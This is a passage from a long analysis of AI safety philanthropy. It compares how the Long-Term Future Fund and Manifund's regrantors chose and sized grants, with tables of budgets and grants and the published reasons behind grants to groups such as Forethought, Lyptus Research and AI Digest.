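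Parikh defended the size of these stipends by pointing out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year at AI companies, and that the fund didn't provide health insurance or an office. Habryka used the 70% rule for Turner's $220,000, but also thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more to cover such costs. Under both rules, a stipend would be 84% to 98% of an industry salary, so Turner's would correspond to a salary of about $224,000 to $262,000. Under the 70% rule alone, it would correspond to about $314,000. Habryka didn't publish the salary figure he used.

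Besides Turner's, the April 2023 report lists 12-month stipends of $14,000, $25,000, $96,000 and $180,000 for AI safety work or study. A rule based on local pay would produce differences like these even if the managers thought all the projects were equally valuable, so a stipend's size is a poor guide to how good they thought the work was.

For individuals, then, managers used numbers more to set the amount of a grant than to decide whether to make it. Parikh's procedure began only after a manager had decided to make the grant. Managers don't seem to have used numbers to set amounts in 2019, when six of the 23 recommended grants were for exactly $30,000, although they funded work as different as research on impact measures and hiring contractors for community projects. Metaculus asked for $150,000, and Habryka recommended $70,000 because he wasn't confident enough to recommend the full amount.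 He didn't explain why his level of confidence justified $70,000 rather than $50,000 or $100,000.

Grants to organizations depended even more on judgment. Habryka considered MIRI one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future, but recommended only $50,000 because it already had enough money for its current size. But he also thought that if the best organizations do far more good than the rest, they might still be the best place for money after other funders have covered their basic needs. He remained confused about this and promised to think more before the next round. For CFAR, he chose a sum that seemed large enough to prevent drastic cuts before that round.

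An estimate could have helped more with the MIRI grant than with a beginner's stipend. The fund had to choose between giving MIRI $50,000 and perhaps several times that. The right amount depended on how quickly extra money became less useful to MIRI, and Habryka could ask its staff about that.

The stipend rule also affected which projects passed, because managers scored applications partly on cost. Under the 70% rule, six months of work would cost $105,000 if the applicant could earn $300,000 a year, but $28,000 if the applicant could earn $80,000. The first applicant had to achieve almost four times as much for the grant to be equally good value. A rough salary estimate could therefore change the result even when a manager never calculated what the research was worth.

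### How much the explanations can prove

The later explanations cover an unusual set of grants. The 15 grants explained in the April 2023 report averaged about $107,000, compared with about $37,000 for all grants in that period. In the next report, Zhang warned that the six grants he had highlighted were probably not typical, and certainly not typical of what an extra donation would fund. He had picked grants that seemed interesting and showed the range of the fund's work.

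Some of the figures don't match either. In the April 2023 report, the longer explanation of a grant to Solomon Sia gives $71,000 for consultation and recommendations on US regulation of prediction markets, but the table lists $138,000 for Sia to lobby a regulator and legalize these markets. The report also lists an event for winners of an alignment contest at $54,543 in one place and $72,000 in another. The amounts may have changed between approval and payment, or Sia may have received two grants, but the report doesn't explain the differences.

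In 2019 the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote about it, so readers rarely learned what the others thought. Habryka said he was giving the reasons that had really persuaded him, even when other reasons would have been easier to defend in public. This is believable because he published awkward doubts about Turner, CFAR and his own housemate, who received $20,000. But the other managers may have been less frank, and Habryka may not have remembered everything that influenced him.

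Managers also wrote some explanations long after the decision, or about other people's decisions. Bergal evaluated the $316,000 grant that the fund made to the training program SERI MATS in June 2022, but Parikh wrote the explanation in 2023, when the program had already grown and he could describe its success. Zhang wrote all six explanations in the following report, although he was the main evaluator of only one or a few of the grants. The main evaluators reviewed what he wrote, but this is still weaker evidence of their reasons than notes from the time would be. Zhang's own notes on the Manifold Markets grant date from March 2022, a month after it was made, and he added his later doubts separately.

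A bigger problem is that the table omits rejected applications. Seven of the eight explanations cite the applicant's record or ability, but rejected applicants may have had good records too. Finding out whether a good record made funding more likely would require comparing funded and rejected applications. After 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund used only fictional examples to describe applications that narrowly missed funding, as it did in *The grant decision boundary*.

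Habryka did publish his feedback on three unsuccessful applications in 2019, including the one from ALLFED. Another was from Jeffrey Ladish, who wanted to study how civilization could recover from collapse. Habryka thought well of Ladish after talking to him, and people Habryka trusted vouched for Ladish. But Habryka doubted that work on recovery was important enough to compete with preventing disasters, and he didn't recommend a grant. In the same round he recommended $30,000 for Turner despite similar doubts about Turner's subject. The clearest difference is that researchers he trusted were excited about Turner's research, while those who vouched for Ladish seem to have vouched mainly for him as a person. This suggests that a good opinion of the applicant wasn't always enough, though one pair of applicants can't establish a rule. In 2023 the fund approved $98,000 for Ladish to start an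 organization working on the risks of AI.

Other grants are missing because the recipients wanted privacy. In the report for 2022 and early 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. In the next report, 13 grantees, who received $529,819, made the same request, and another 25, who received $790,251, are listed without their names. Zhang had come to somewhat dislike this practice and suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because having a public funding source can be a nuisance, though at least one colleague disagreed.

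Finally, a manager may have made a calculation and not published it. The guess in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 report was that managers made calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. As a rough check, suppose the 15 longer explanations in that report were a random sample, and managers always mentioned a calculation if they had made one. The chance of finding no calculations among the 15 would be 46% if managers made them for 5% of grants, and 3.5% if they made them for 20%.

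So either the true share was near the bottom of the range, or managers left some calculations out. The second is quite possible, since a manager might have used an old estimate for a whole class of stipends, or made a rough one and thrown it away. But these 15 grants were nearly three times the average size, and a calculation is more likely to be worth the time for a larger grant. If managers made calculations mainly for large grants, it is more surprising that none appears for these 15.

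## How regranting programs hand budgets to individuals

At the LTFF, one manager's enthusiasm often carried a grant, but the average score still had to pass a threshold. A Manifund regrantor doesn't need anyone else's vote. Manifund set out the procedure when it launched the program in 2023:

1. A donor gives money to the charity behind the site and divides it among regrantors. Donors can also let Manifund divide it for them.
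2. A regrantor finds a project, often through a conversation with someone they already know. People looking for money can also post proposals on the site, where any regrantor may pick them up.
3. The regrantor decides alone whether to fund the project and how much to give, and writes a public explanation.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the organization's mission.
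5. The money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

The staff check doesn't cover whether the project is a good use of the money, so an honest and legal AI safety project should pass even if it has almost no chance of success. Staff could perhaps stop a dangerous project because it conflicts with the mission, but the published rules don't define what would count as a conflict.

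For the 2025 program, Manifund advertised that it could, when necessary, get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. The LTFF's median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days from applying, but Manifund's figure excludes the time the regrantor takes to decide.

### Budgets

| Program | Money | Regrantors | Budget for each |
|---|---|---|---|
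| 2023 | $1.5 million from one anonymous donor, plus smaller grants; about $2 million planned over six months | 14 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| 2025 | $2.25 million raised by the launch; about $2 million given away | 10 at launch, 13 in all | $100,000 or more |
| 2026, smaller plan | $2 million | 10 to 15 | $100,000 to start |
| 2026, larger plan | $5 million | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people with a good record, $50,000 for 20 others |

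The starting budgets in the larger plan total $4 million. The remaining $1 million could pay for top-ups, which Manifund planned to give to regrantors who made exciting grants. As of early December 2026, Manifund doesn't seem to have published how much it had raised for the year.

Manifund also hadn't settled how many people should share the smaller sum. In a follow-up to its fundraising appeal, it listed 34 potential regrantors and said that with $2 million, it would love to give each of them $50,000. That would total $1.7 million and fund more than twice as many regrantors as the original plan. Many of the 34 had said yes, but Manifund didn't yet know whether others were interested.

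Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its own running costs. The regrantors in the first program were volunteers. Austin Chen, a founder of both Manifold Markets and Manifund, wrote in the comments on the 2023 launch that deciding whether to pay them by the grant, by the hour or by commission was tricky. He suspected that an earlier program's pay had created bad incentives, so Manifund postponed the decision until after the launch.

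### Choosing the regrantors

Nobody reviews a regrantor's judgment grant by grant, so Manifund has to do most of the evaluation when it chooses the person. In 2026 it looked for what it called taste, dealflow and hustle. Taste is the ability to recognize good people and projects before others do. Dealflow is a supply of opportunities, usually from the regrantor's job and acquaintances, and hustle is the energy to find more. Candidates needed at least one of these and preferably several.

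The 2025 criteria were similar but put more weight on how much time regrantors had. Manifund wanted people who could spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. It also tried to choose people from different cities, research areas and employers, and mostly avoided those who could already get projects funded through a foundation, because giving them budgets would make less difference.

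One exception was Aidan O'Gara, who made grants at Longview, a philanthropic adviser that rarely considered anything under $200,000. A Manifund budget let him make small or unusual grants that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. For 2026, Manifund invited professional grantmakers from several organizations, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

The 2026 list also includes Linch Zhang, Oliver Habryka, Thomas Larsen and Adam Gleave, who had all been LTFF managers. For these four, regranting would change who has to agree with their decisions more than whose intuition guides the grants.

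Manifund's first regrantors included its own staff. In 2023, Chen and Rachel Weinberg, an engineer on the site, each had $50,000 to give away. A reader complained that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was in a relationship with Chen. Chen replied that they had recently married, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that they both needed to make real grants to understand the product they were building. Other readers thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for that. Chen asked critics to judge Weinberg's grants instead. She was later one of the four people behind the early grant that Manifund now considers its best.

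Past grants are also supposed to determine who gets more money. Manifund compares regranting budgets to a prediction market, where people who forecast well gain influence, and to startup investing, where founders who sell a company go on to invest in new ones. But grants have no clear measure of success like a market's resolution or a company's sale price. A regrantor who gave away $154,000, the 2025 average, could make about ten grants of Manifund's usual size. If one grant in a hundred is a hit, that regrantor has about a 10% chance of making one in a year, and it may take several more years for anyone to recognize it. Top-ups within the same program therefore have to depend on another intuition, Manifund's sense of which grants look exciting.

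### Regrantors who spend their own money

Manifund said that many of its best regrantors had been employees of AI companies, who had taste but little money they could spend. By 2026 some of them had become rich, so Manifund asked them to fund part of their own budgets. It had tried this with Leo Gao's program of very small grants.

Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 could also ask to join as a self-funded regrantor. Manifund offered to handle grant agreements, payments and fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives money on behalf of a person or project that isn't a charity. Fiscal sponsorship is useful because many donors keep their money in donor-advised funds, accounts that usually pay out only to established charities, so they can't easily use that money to pay a researcher's rent or travel costs.

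Self-funded regrantors can also make investments and loans, and any proceeds normally return to their Manifund account. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, another AI safety fund, arranged a $400,000 investment in one company and lent $400,000 to another.

But the usual argument for regranting doesn't apply to donors who choose the projects themselves, because they aren't delegating. Whether the money is well spent depends on which employees got rich and want to give, and Manifund has less reason to turn away someone with poor taste in projects who is giving their own money.

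### The Future Fund

Manifund copied the idea from the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) announced a first group of 21 regrantors, each with a budget of $250,000 to a few million dollars to spend in about six months. They wanted to decentralize decisions because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities.

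By June 2022 the Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors with budgets, and more than 50 others who could recommend grants but had no budget. It had set aside over $100 million for them, or roughly $1 million for each person with a budget. The fund also ran an open call for applications, and described both programs as tests of funding models. It concluded that regranting was very promising for finding new people and projects, according to Manifund, but FTX collapsed that November.

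The Future Fund paid its regrantors and kept their identities private, while Manifund did not pay its regrantors and made their names public. Other people can therefore check the records of Manifund's regrantors, and applicants know whom to approach.

### The case for delegation

One argument for regranting is that there are few professional grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked in AI safety grantmaking and together directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, with more than $1 billion a year expected soon. At $1 billion, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. A foundation can hire more people, but it then has to train, manage and trust them. Manifund argues that giving budgets to people who already have other jobs is much easier to scale.

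It also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. A machine learning researcher may know two or three unusually able students who need a few months' pay, and she can fund them without much investigation because she has already worked with them. A professional with $20 million to spend has presumably made the obvious grants already, and the last $100,000 may go to slightly enlarging an organization that has plenty of money.

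This is a comparison between marginal grants, so the researcher doesn't have to be the better grantmaker overall. As an illustration, if the value of each person's next dollar is inversely proportional to what they have already given, the professional's next dollar after $20 million is worth 1/200 of what it was after the first $100,000. The researcher's $100,000 then does more good unless the professional is 200 times as good at grantmaking. Real opportunities probably don't run out that fast for someone who looks for them full-time, and a professional who can found new organizations may never run out of them.

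The argument also gets weaker as budgets grow. The average regrantor gave away more than $100,000 in 2025, and under the larger plan for 2026, fifteen people would start with $200,000 each. Their last grants are the relevant ones for a donor deciding whether to add to the pool. Once the researcher has funded the two or three students, they have to assess strangers, as other grantmakers do.

In 2025, Manifund advised regrantors to look for grants within their own networks that big funders hadn't seen, to groups that had raised less than $1 million, where a few weeks' delay would matter. For example, it was less excited about Evan Hubinger's grant to the training program MATS than about his grants to people he mentored there, who had less money and were less visible. But it didn't want regrantors to follow the advice too strictly, because a large funder may know about a project and reject it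 for fear of bad publicity, or may be wrong about it.

It is unclear whether regrantors spend more time per dollar than the LTFF. Thirteen regrantors working five hours a month each would have 780 hours a year, or one hour for every $2,600 they gave in 2025. The LTFF had about one hour for every $3,300 in its busiest period. Any advantage regrantors have comes from what they already know and from not having to spend most of their hours on applications they will reject.

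Regrantors can be slow to spend their budgets even when the procedure is fast. When Manifund launched in 2023, Ozzie Gooen, who had also worked with the LTFF, warned that regrantors might fail to spend their budgets because finding good recipients is hard. Chen replied that this was one of his main worries. A few weeks after regrantors had received their budgets, grants were going out more slowly than he had expected.

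Manifund also thinks that people who decide alone, under their own names, will make more speculative grants than a committee would. A regrantor who loves an unusual project can fund it without persuading two colleagues to score it above 1. Gooen preferred the LTFF's averaging of scores and thought he made better grants as part of a team. He suggested that regrantors might lead small teams, and that Manifund could employ someone full-time to gather information about applicants for all of them. Chen agreed that a vote made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000, but he preferred speed for those under about $20,000.

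### When one approval is enough

When a project needs only one approval, its chance of funding rises with the number of regrantors who consider it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 13 regrantors look at a good but strange project and each independently has a 10% chance of backing it. The chance that none does is 0.9^13, or about 25%, so the project has about a 75% chance of getting money, compared with 10% if only one regrantor had considered it.

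The same rule also helps harmful projects. Suppose each regrantor has only a 2% chance of being fooled by one.

| Independent regrantors | Chance that someone funds the good project (10% each) | Chance that someone funds the harmful project (2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 13 | 75% | 23% |
| 35 | 97% | 51% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 87% |

Increasing the number of regrantors from 1 to 13 mostly raises the good project's chance of being funded. Increasing it from 35, the number in Manifund's larger plan, to the Future Fund's 100 raises that chance by less than three percentage points, but raises the harmful project's chance by 36. A program that keeps adding equally careful regrantors will eventually fund more harmful projects and very few additional good ones.

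Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this problem doesn't require bad motives. In their model, each member of a group can start something that affects everyone, and each cares only about the common good. If all of them act on their own judgment, the group goes ahead more often than it should, because everyone's estimate contains some error and the person who acts tends to be the one whose error most favored acting. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since every other potential bidder thought the item was worth less.

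Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The EA Forum's article on the curse lists some ways to do this, such as adopting a joint decision procedure, talking with the group before acting, or deferring to what others believe. The LTFF's vote was a joint procedure. A regrantor who emails other funders before paying is talking with the group, and one who refuses to fund anything the LTFF rejected is deferring.

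A milder rule would require two regrantors to agree. With 13 regrantors and the same invented probabilities, this cuts the harmful project's chance of funding from 23% to about 3%, but also the good project's from 75% to 38%. If the two kinds of project are equally common, requiring only one approval is still better unless a harmful project does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a good one does good. The choice of rule therefore depends on how bad the worst projects are, which nobody at Manifund or the LTFF has measured.

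Real regrantors aren't independent, and most never see most projects. If only three of the 13 hear about the good project, its chance of funding is 27% instead of 75%. If all 13 think exactly alike, its chance is 10% however many of them see it. Regrantors also read each other's comments. Manifund describes how Hubinger's endorsement of one proposal led Weinberg and Ryan Kidd to add money from their own budgets, and presents this as a benefit of the community. It probably does benefit the recipient, but support from three regrantors in a case like this doesn't amount to three separate judgments.

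Some people think the curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the 2016 paper itself concedes that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. People who acted against the majority have sometimes done a great deal of good. The curse also matters less when a bad project is merely useless, because a regrantor who overrates it only wastes $15,000.

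### Projects that other funders have rejected

Regrantors also have to worry about adverse selection. Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned new funders that if a fairly well-known project still needs money, the LTFF or another funder has quite likely already looked at it and turned it down, sometimes for reasons the funder couldn't share.

Suppose half of 100 projects are good, and the first funder to see them backs 70% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 15 good projects and 45 bad ones. A second funder would then be choosing from a pool in which only a quarter of the projects are good, and might not know that the pool has changed.

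Zhang disguised his examples, many of which another funder or a private donor later supported. One academic asked for money for a promising line of safety research in a field no LTFF manager knew. Zhang eventually found a respected scientist nearby, who told him the supposedly new idea was a common line of inquiry. Another applicant sounded promising and clever but had already received an LTFF grant, produced no results and never explained why. In another case, a different funder told Zhang about serious doubts over the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous. He also investigated rumors about an applicant and found enough problems with their character that he wouldn't recommend a grant. He gave plagiarism, faked data and broken contracts as examples of the evidence he meant in such cases.

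A regrantor could have learned about the failed earlier grant by asking the applicant, but not about the rumors, and perhaps not about the scientist's opinion. Local knowledge helps most when the regrantor has known the applicant for years, and much less when the applicant is a stranger who posted a proposal on the website.

Zhang also included a case where caution was a mistake. He had minor worries about an applicant and began to investigate, but another funder paid first, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and became fairly sure that nothing he had feared had happened. In another example, several donors funded projects quickly because they were confident the LTFF would have funded them, but the LTFF had already rejected some of the projects.

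The meaning of a rejection depends on the reason for it. A reader, Niki Kotsenko, noted that a rejection is a very bad sign if most rejected applicants are people nobody should fund, but no evidence against an applicant if the funder ran out of money. The LTFF was short of money in August 2023, when Zhang was writing, so a regrantor who avoided everything the fund turned down would have missed many projects that the fund had recently considered good enough. Zhang himself wrote that the managers rejected most applications because they didn't expect the results to justify the cost, not because of hidden dangers.

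#### Asking the other funders

Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs his own grants program, asked why funders didn't have a private channel where one funder could ask the others what they thought of an applicant. Zhang replied that he and others were working on it. Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection and the sensitivity of the information made this hard for most applications.

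Chen thought checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but that for smaller grants each extra step delayed the applicant and interrupted someone. A program with fixed rounds can send other funders 40 names at once, while one that makes grants continuously has to ask about each one separately. Manifund had checked only two of its roughly 20 grants with other funders by then, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. Zhang's examples made Chen somewhat more inclined to check.

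A commenter called Yellow objected to the channel itself, arguing that if a criticism is too private or too unkind to publish, it isn't fair to circulate it among the only people who could fund the applicant. Yellow thought that faked data should be exposed publicly, but that an acquaintance's low opinion of somebody's papers shouldn't be passed on, so that the next funder forms an independent view. Another reader was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they wouldn't also tell the applicant.

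Zhang accepted part of this. He thought one funder shouldn't tell another that a proposal had missed its threshold, or share its opinion of public research that the other could read. But he would share an expert's view that an applicant had misrepresented their work, because he doubted that other busy funders would discover this themselves. That seems about right for regrantors. If 13 of them all hear that the LTFF gave a project a 2.1, an unusual idea no longer gets 13 separate chances. They lose nothing of value by all hearing that an applicant invented results.

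Public comments could partly serve this purpose. Chen suggested a channel where only grantmakers could post but anyone could read, and guessed that he would be happy to share 97% of his thoughts there. Dawn Drescher, a founder of AI Safety Impact Markets, thought a published reason for rejection could even help an applicant. If a funder wrote that it couldn't find an expert to assess the project, others would stop assuming that something was wrong with the project. Zhang worried that public rejections would spread from one funder to the next and discourage people from applying.

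Manifund's *Trace* now compiles information on AI safety grants from public sources into one database. It can show a regrantor who has already funded an applicant, but not who has turned the applicant down, because it only lists grants that were made.

How much a regrantor should rely on other funders also depends on whether those funders investigate for themselves. Michael Dickens argued that the more people in a field defer to others, the more you should investigate. The donors who guessed what the LTFF would fund were relying on an investigation that had reached the opposite conclusion from the one they assumed. For a regrantor who has asked other funders and still disagrees, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) describes a version of the winner's curse, in which liking a project more than your peers do is evidence that you are overrating it. The regrantor should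 then lower their estimate, though not necessarily by enough to reject the project.

#### Rare successes and rare disasters

Chen doubted that Manifund should spend much on the problem. He compared its work to investing in very young companies, where missing the one enormous success costs far more than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that a bad grant, unlike a bad investment, can do harm beyond the lost money. It might fund outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support someone careless with dangerous information.

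Chen answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about zero, so funding everything produces +600. A stricter funder who picked ten projects, none of them harmful, would need a more than 60% chance of including the big success to do better, leaving aside the money saved on the other 90. In the second set, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything produces −1,000 and careful screening matters a great deal.

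He thought reality was closer to the first. His intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often look unpromising at first, as Manifold Markets did to several funders who turned it down. He runs a program that depends on this being true, and one successful company he founded himself is thin evidence for it. But Kaufman didn't give a count of harmful grants either.

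### The argument in late 2026

In November 2026, when people expected a great deal of new money from AI companies' employees, Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, felt that the field might be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 and asked which grants had done the most harm. Chen replied that he thought the major errors had been failures to fund good things. This was only an impression, and no one in the short discussion named a specific harmful grant.

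Young was more concerned about how regrantors had affected the people around them. He had heard that some groups of friends began trying to impress the regrantors among them, and that at least one regrantor chose recipients they found attractive. These reports are secondhand, but they describe a risk that a committee reduces, since other members can ask how a colleague knows an applicant. Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest. The Future Fund had kept regrantors' names private to avoid distorting social life in this way. Chen respected that reason but suspected that the policy hadn't really worked.

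Days later, Chen (2026) published *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, which contains questions he had written for a strategy summit in October and comments from about five people. The first question was how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that several of the field's largest donors, not just the companies' employees, had much of their wealth invested in AI.

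An employee who regrants their own money and plans to give away $1 million in shares would have $200,000 left after such a crash, and many of the other donors a grantee might turn to would lose a similar proportion. A commenter suggested that this might be tolerable, because money for AI safety could be worth much less if AI had stalled.

The risk of a crash is a reason to give soon. But *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that donors who don't know much usually do better to wait until they know more, and a new regrantor with a small network is in that position. An employee could sell the shares now and keep the cash until they find a good project, which would remove most of the exposure to a crash without rushing the grants.

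## The reasons regrantors publish for their grants

Manifund requires every regrant to be public, so donors can compare how much a regrantor gave with what they wrote about it. In July 2026, Manifund's dashboard listed 146 grants totaling about $1.98 million for the 2025 program, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The average grant was about $13,600, but the median was about $6,000, and almost half the grants were for $5,000 or less. Six grants of more than $50,000 accounted for a third of the money, although Manifund had described the program as a source of $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects.

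Eight projects received $1.11 million, or 56% of the total. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society could manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, received the most, with $365,000 from five regrantors. Lyptus Research, a small Sydney group that tests AI models' hacking ability, received $150,000 from one regrantor. The other six were Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong ($135,000); Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers ($115,000); a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI ($100,000); AI Digest, a website that demonstrates what AI can do ($97,000); a team working on an unusual branch of decision theory ($80,000); and a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk ($70,000).

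Even this understates the concentration, because the dashboard treats each proposal as a separate project. The founder of Lyptus Research had already received $73,000 for two earlier proposals. If those proposals count as part of the same project, the top eight's share rises to 60%.

### Small grants and large ones

Regrantors used their budgets in very different ways. Ryan Kidd runs MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, and Joel Becker works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

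| Regrantor | Grants in the 2025 program | Total | Average | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd | 38 | $213,000 | $5,600 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Nanda | 22 | $448,000 | $20,400 | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Becker | 11 | $350,000 | $31,800 | $31,700 | $100,000 |

Only three of Kidd's grants exceeded $10,000. Nanda also made many small grants, and his average is high mostly because he gave Forethought $200,000 in February 2026. Without that grant, his average would be $11,800. Becker's funding was the most concentrated of the three, with $223,000 going to Lyptus and its founder.

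The size of a grant doesn't reliably show how much the regrantor liked the project. Nanda called his $5,000 grant to AI Digest a token amount, because the organization wanted so much money that he would have had to study its finances before giving more. Becker has sometimes made small grants to signal interest without endorsing a project, partly so that funders don't all wait for someone else to go first. In a discussion of his approach, one commenter hoped that bigger budgets would let regrantors fund whole projects instead of adding $1,000 or $2,000 as a signal.

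### What the comments contain

Seven of Manifund's project pages account for 22 of the 146 grants and 40% of the money. They cover five of the eight largest projects, an earlier grant to Lyptus's founder and a $502 travel grant. Regrantors who funded these projects left 18 comments on the pages, and none contains an explicit estimate of a project's value. The table combines each regrantor's comments on the same recipient.

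| Regrantor and recipient | Amount | Knows the people or their work | Trusted references | Useful for the regrantor's own work | Other funders unlikely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, Forethought | $200,000 | A little | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perez, Forethought | $100,000 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bates, Forethought | $50,000 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Becker, Lyptus and its founder | $182,000 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
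| Larsen, decision theory | $40,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nanda, Asterisk | $60,000 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chen, Asterisk | $10,000 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Becker, AI Digest | $71,700 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Larsen, AI Digest | $10,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chen, AI Digest | $10,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nanda, AI Digest | $5,000 | Yes | No | No | No |

The most common reason regrantors give, as at the LTFF, is a good opinion of the applicants or their earlier work. Regrantors also knew things from their jobs that an LTFF manager reading an application often wouldn't have known. Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote on Forethought's page that its research had been one of the biggest influences on his own and had suggested topics that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered. This is good evidence that the research is useful to researchers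 like him, but weaker evidence that it has made AI safer.

A reader named Serhat later asked Forethought what independently verifiable outcome would show that its work was succeeding. Serhat also criticized its paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, saying that estimates of one important input ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, which was wide enough to reverse the conclusion.

Becker's reason for supporting AI Digest also came from his job. He wanted ways to evaluate AI outside standard benchmarks, and the site's AI Village lets the public watch several AI agents pursue open-ended goals. He admitted on AI Digest's page that it was unclear what to learn from the results so far, because the sample was tiny and he couldn't tell how well the team had set up the agents. He saw this as a reason to explore the idea further.

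#### Learning from one grant before making the next

Becker asked Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer, to apply for his first grant in 2025. Peters was spending about a day and a half a week on AI safety, and $32,000 would pay for him to spend four days a week on it for three months. In the comments on Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering*, Becker explained that he made the grant mainly because his METR colleagues were unusually excited about Peters.

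By April 2026, Peters had founded Lyptus Research and published a study comparing AI models with ten security professionals on hacking tasks. Becker thought the study was careful and its time estimates were reasonable, though he guessed the newest models would solve all its tasks. Peters then asked Lyptus's potential funders for $100,000 to cover the next two months. Becker thought this was too little. He wasn't ready to support $500,000, but thought discussions should start at that amount. He gave $150,000, which was all he had left.

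Becker didn't want the team to waste time fundraising. Its budget included $25,000 a month for three staff, so if all three spent two weeks on applications, it would cost $12,500, an eighth of the original request. He didn't make this calculation in his comments, but it supports his argument for a larger grant if he was right about the team.

#### What other funders would do

Regrantors often mentioned other funders, but they rarely worked out what would happen without their grant. On Asterisk's page, Nanda wrote that funders had overlooked the blogging fellowship, so he wasn't worried about adverse selection. He had also discussed the plans with the organizer and knew several people who were interested in taking part and whom he wanted to see write more.

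The application describes the funding gap differently. Open Philanthropy was still the main funder of Asterisk's programs, and the editors wanted other donors so that neither they nor the fellows would seem too close to one organization. If Open Philanthropy would have paid for the fellowship anyway, the main benefit of Nanda's $60,000 was more independence from Open Philanthropy. That may have been worth the money, but it is a different benefit from funding a project that nobody else would. The application requested $40,000 for a contractor and $30,000 for stipends but didn't give the number of fellows, so a donor couldn't calculate the cost per fellow.

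AI Digest published more of the figures needed for a calculation. In June 2025 it expected that Open Philanthropy might cover most or all of the cost of continuing at its current size, which would leave it needing $0 to $80,000 to continue or $580,000 to $780,000 to grow. The value of a regrant therefore depended largely on the value of growth, but none of the four regrantors estimated that value. According to Becker, Chen worried that other funders could easily consider the project. Becker replied that those funders undervalued it because they saw it as communications work, while he saw it as science.

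Nanda asked grantmakers whether large donors would fill Forethought's funding gap. They told him this was unlikely, although Open Philanthropy and Longview both spoke well of the organization. Forethought had raised $5.2 million in the previous year, and he didn't think his money was critical, but he thought it would make the organization more comfortable with growing quickly. He also hadn't found a better use for his budget, though he said this was a minor factor.

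#### Price and the chance of harm

Regrantors cited low costs for other grants too. Gavin Leech, a researcher, gave $97,000 toward the film partly because he could confirm that the filmmaker's AI-assisted method cost less than a tenth as much as traditional production. That comparison doesn't show that funding a film was a cheap way to reduce risk. Kidd paid the full $5,167 that an AI safety office in Sydney needed for two months. He doubted that the city had enough researchers or new organizations to fill the office, but he explained on Manifund that the sum was fairly small and the need was urgent.

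The decision theory grant is the hardest of these to evaluate. The team studies acausal interactions, in which agents who can't influence each other may still cooperate by predicting each other's choices. It wants AI systems to handle such situations well. Thomas Larsen, the former LTFF manager, wrote in the comments on Manifund's *Acausal safety* that the team might well make no progress, and that progress might not help even if it came. He funded the work because people he trusted spoke highly of the team and he expected its members to weigh the dangers carefully. He added that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, didn't fund such work.

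Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project has a 60% chance of achieving nothing, a 25% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is +10, but swapping the last two probabilities makes it −10. Nobody can judge these probabilities accurately enough to tell the two cases apart, so an explicit estimate would mainly have shown how much depended on Larsen's trust in the team.

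### Short comments and missing ones

Some large grants have short explanations. Perez wrote 36 words about his $100,000 grant to Forethought. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, gave the same amount to Apart Research and explained it in one sentence, saying he thought hands-on experiments were probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart had run them well.

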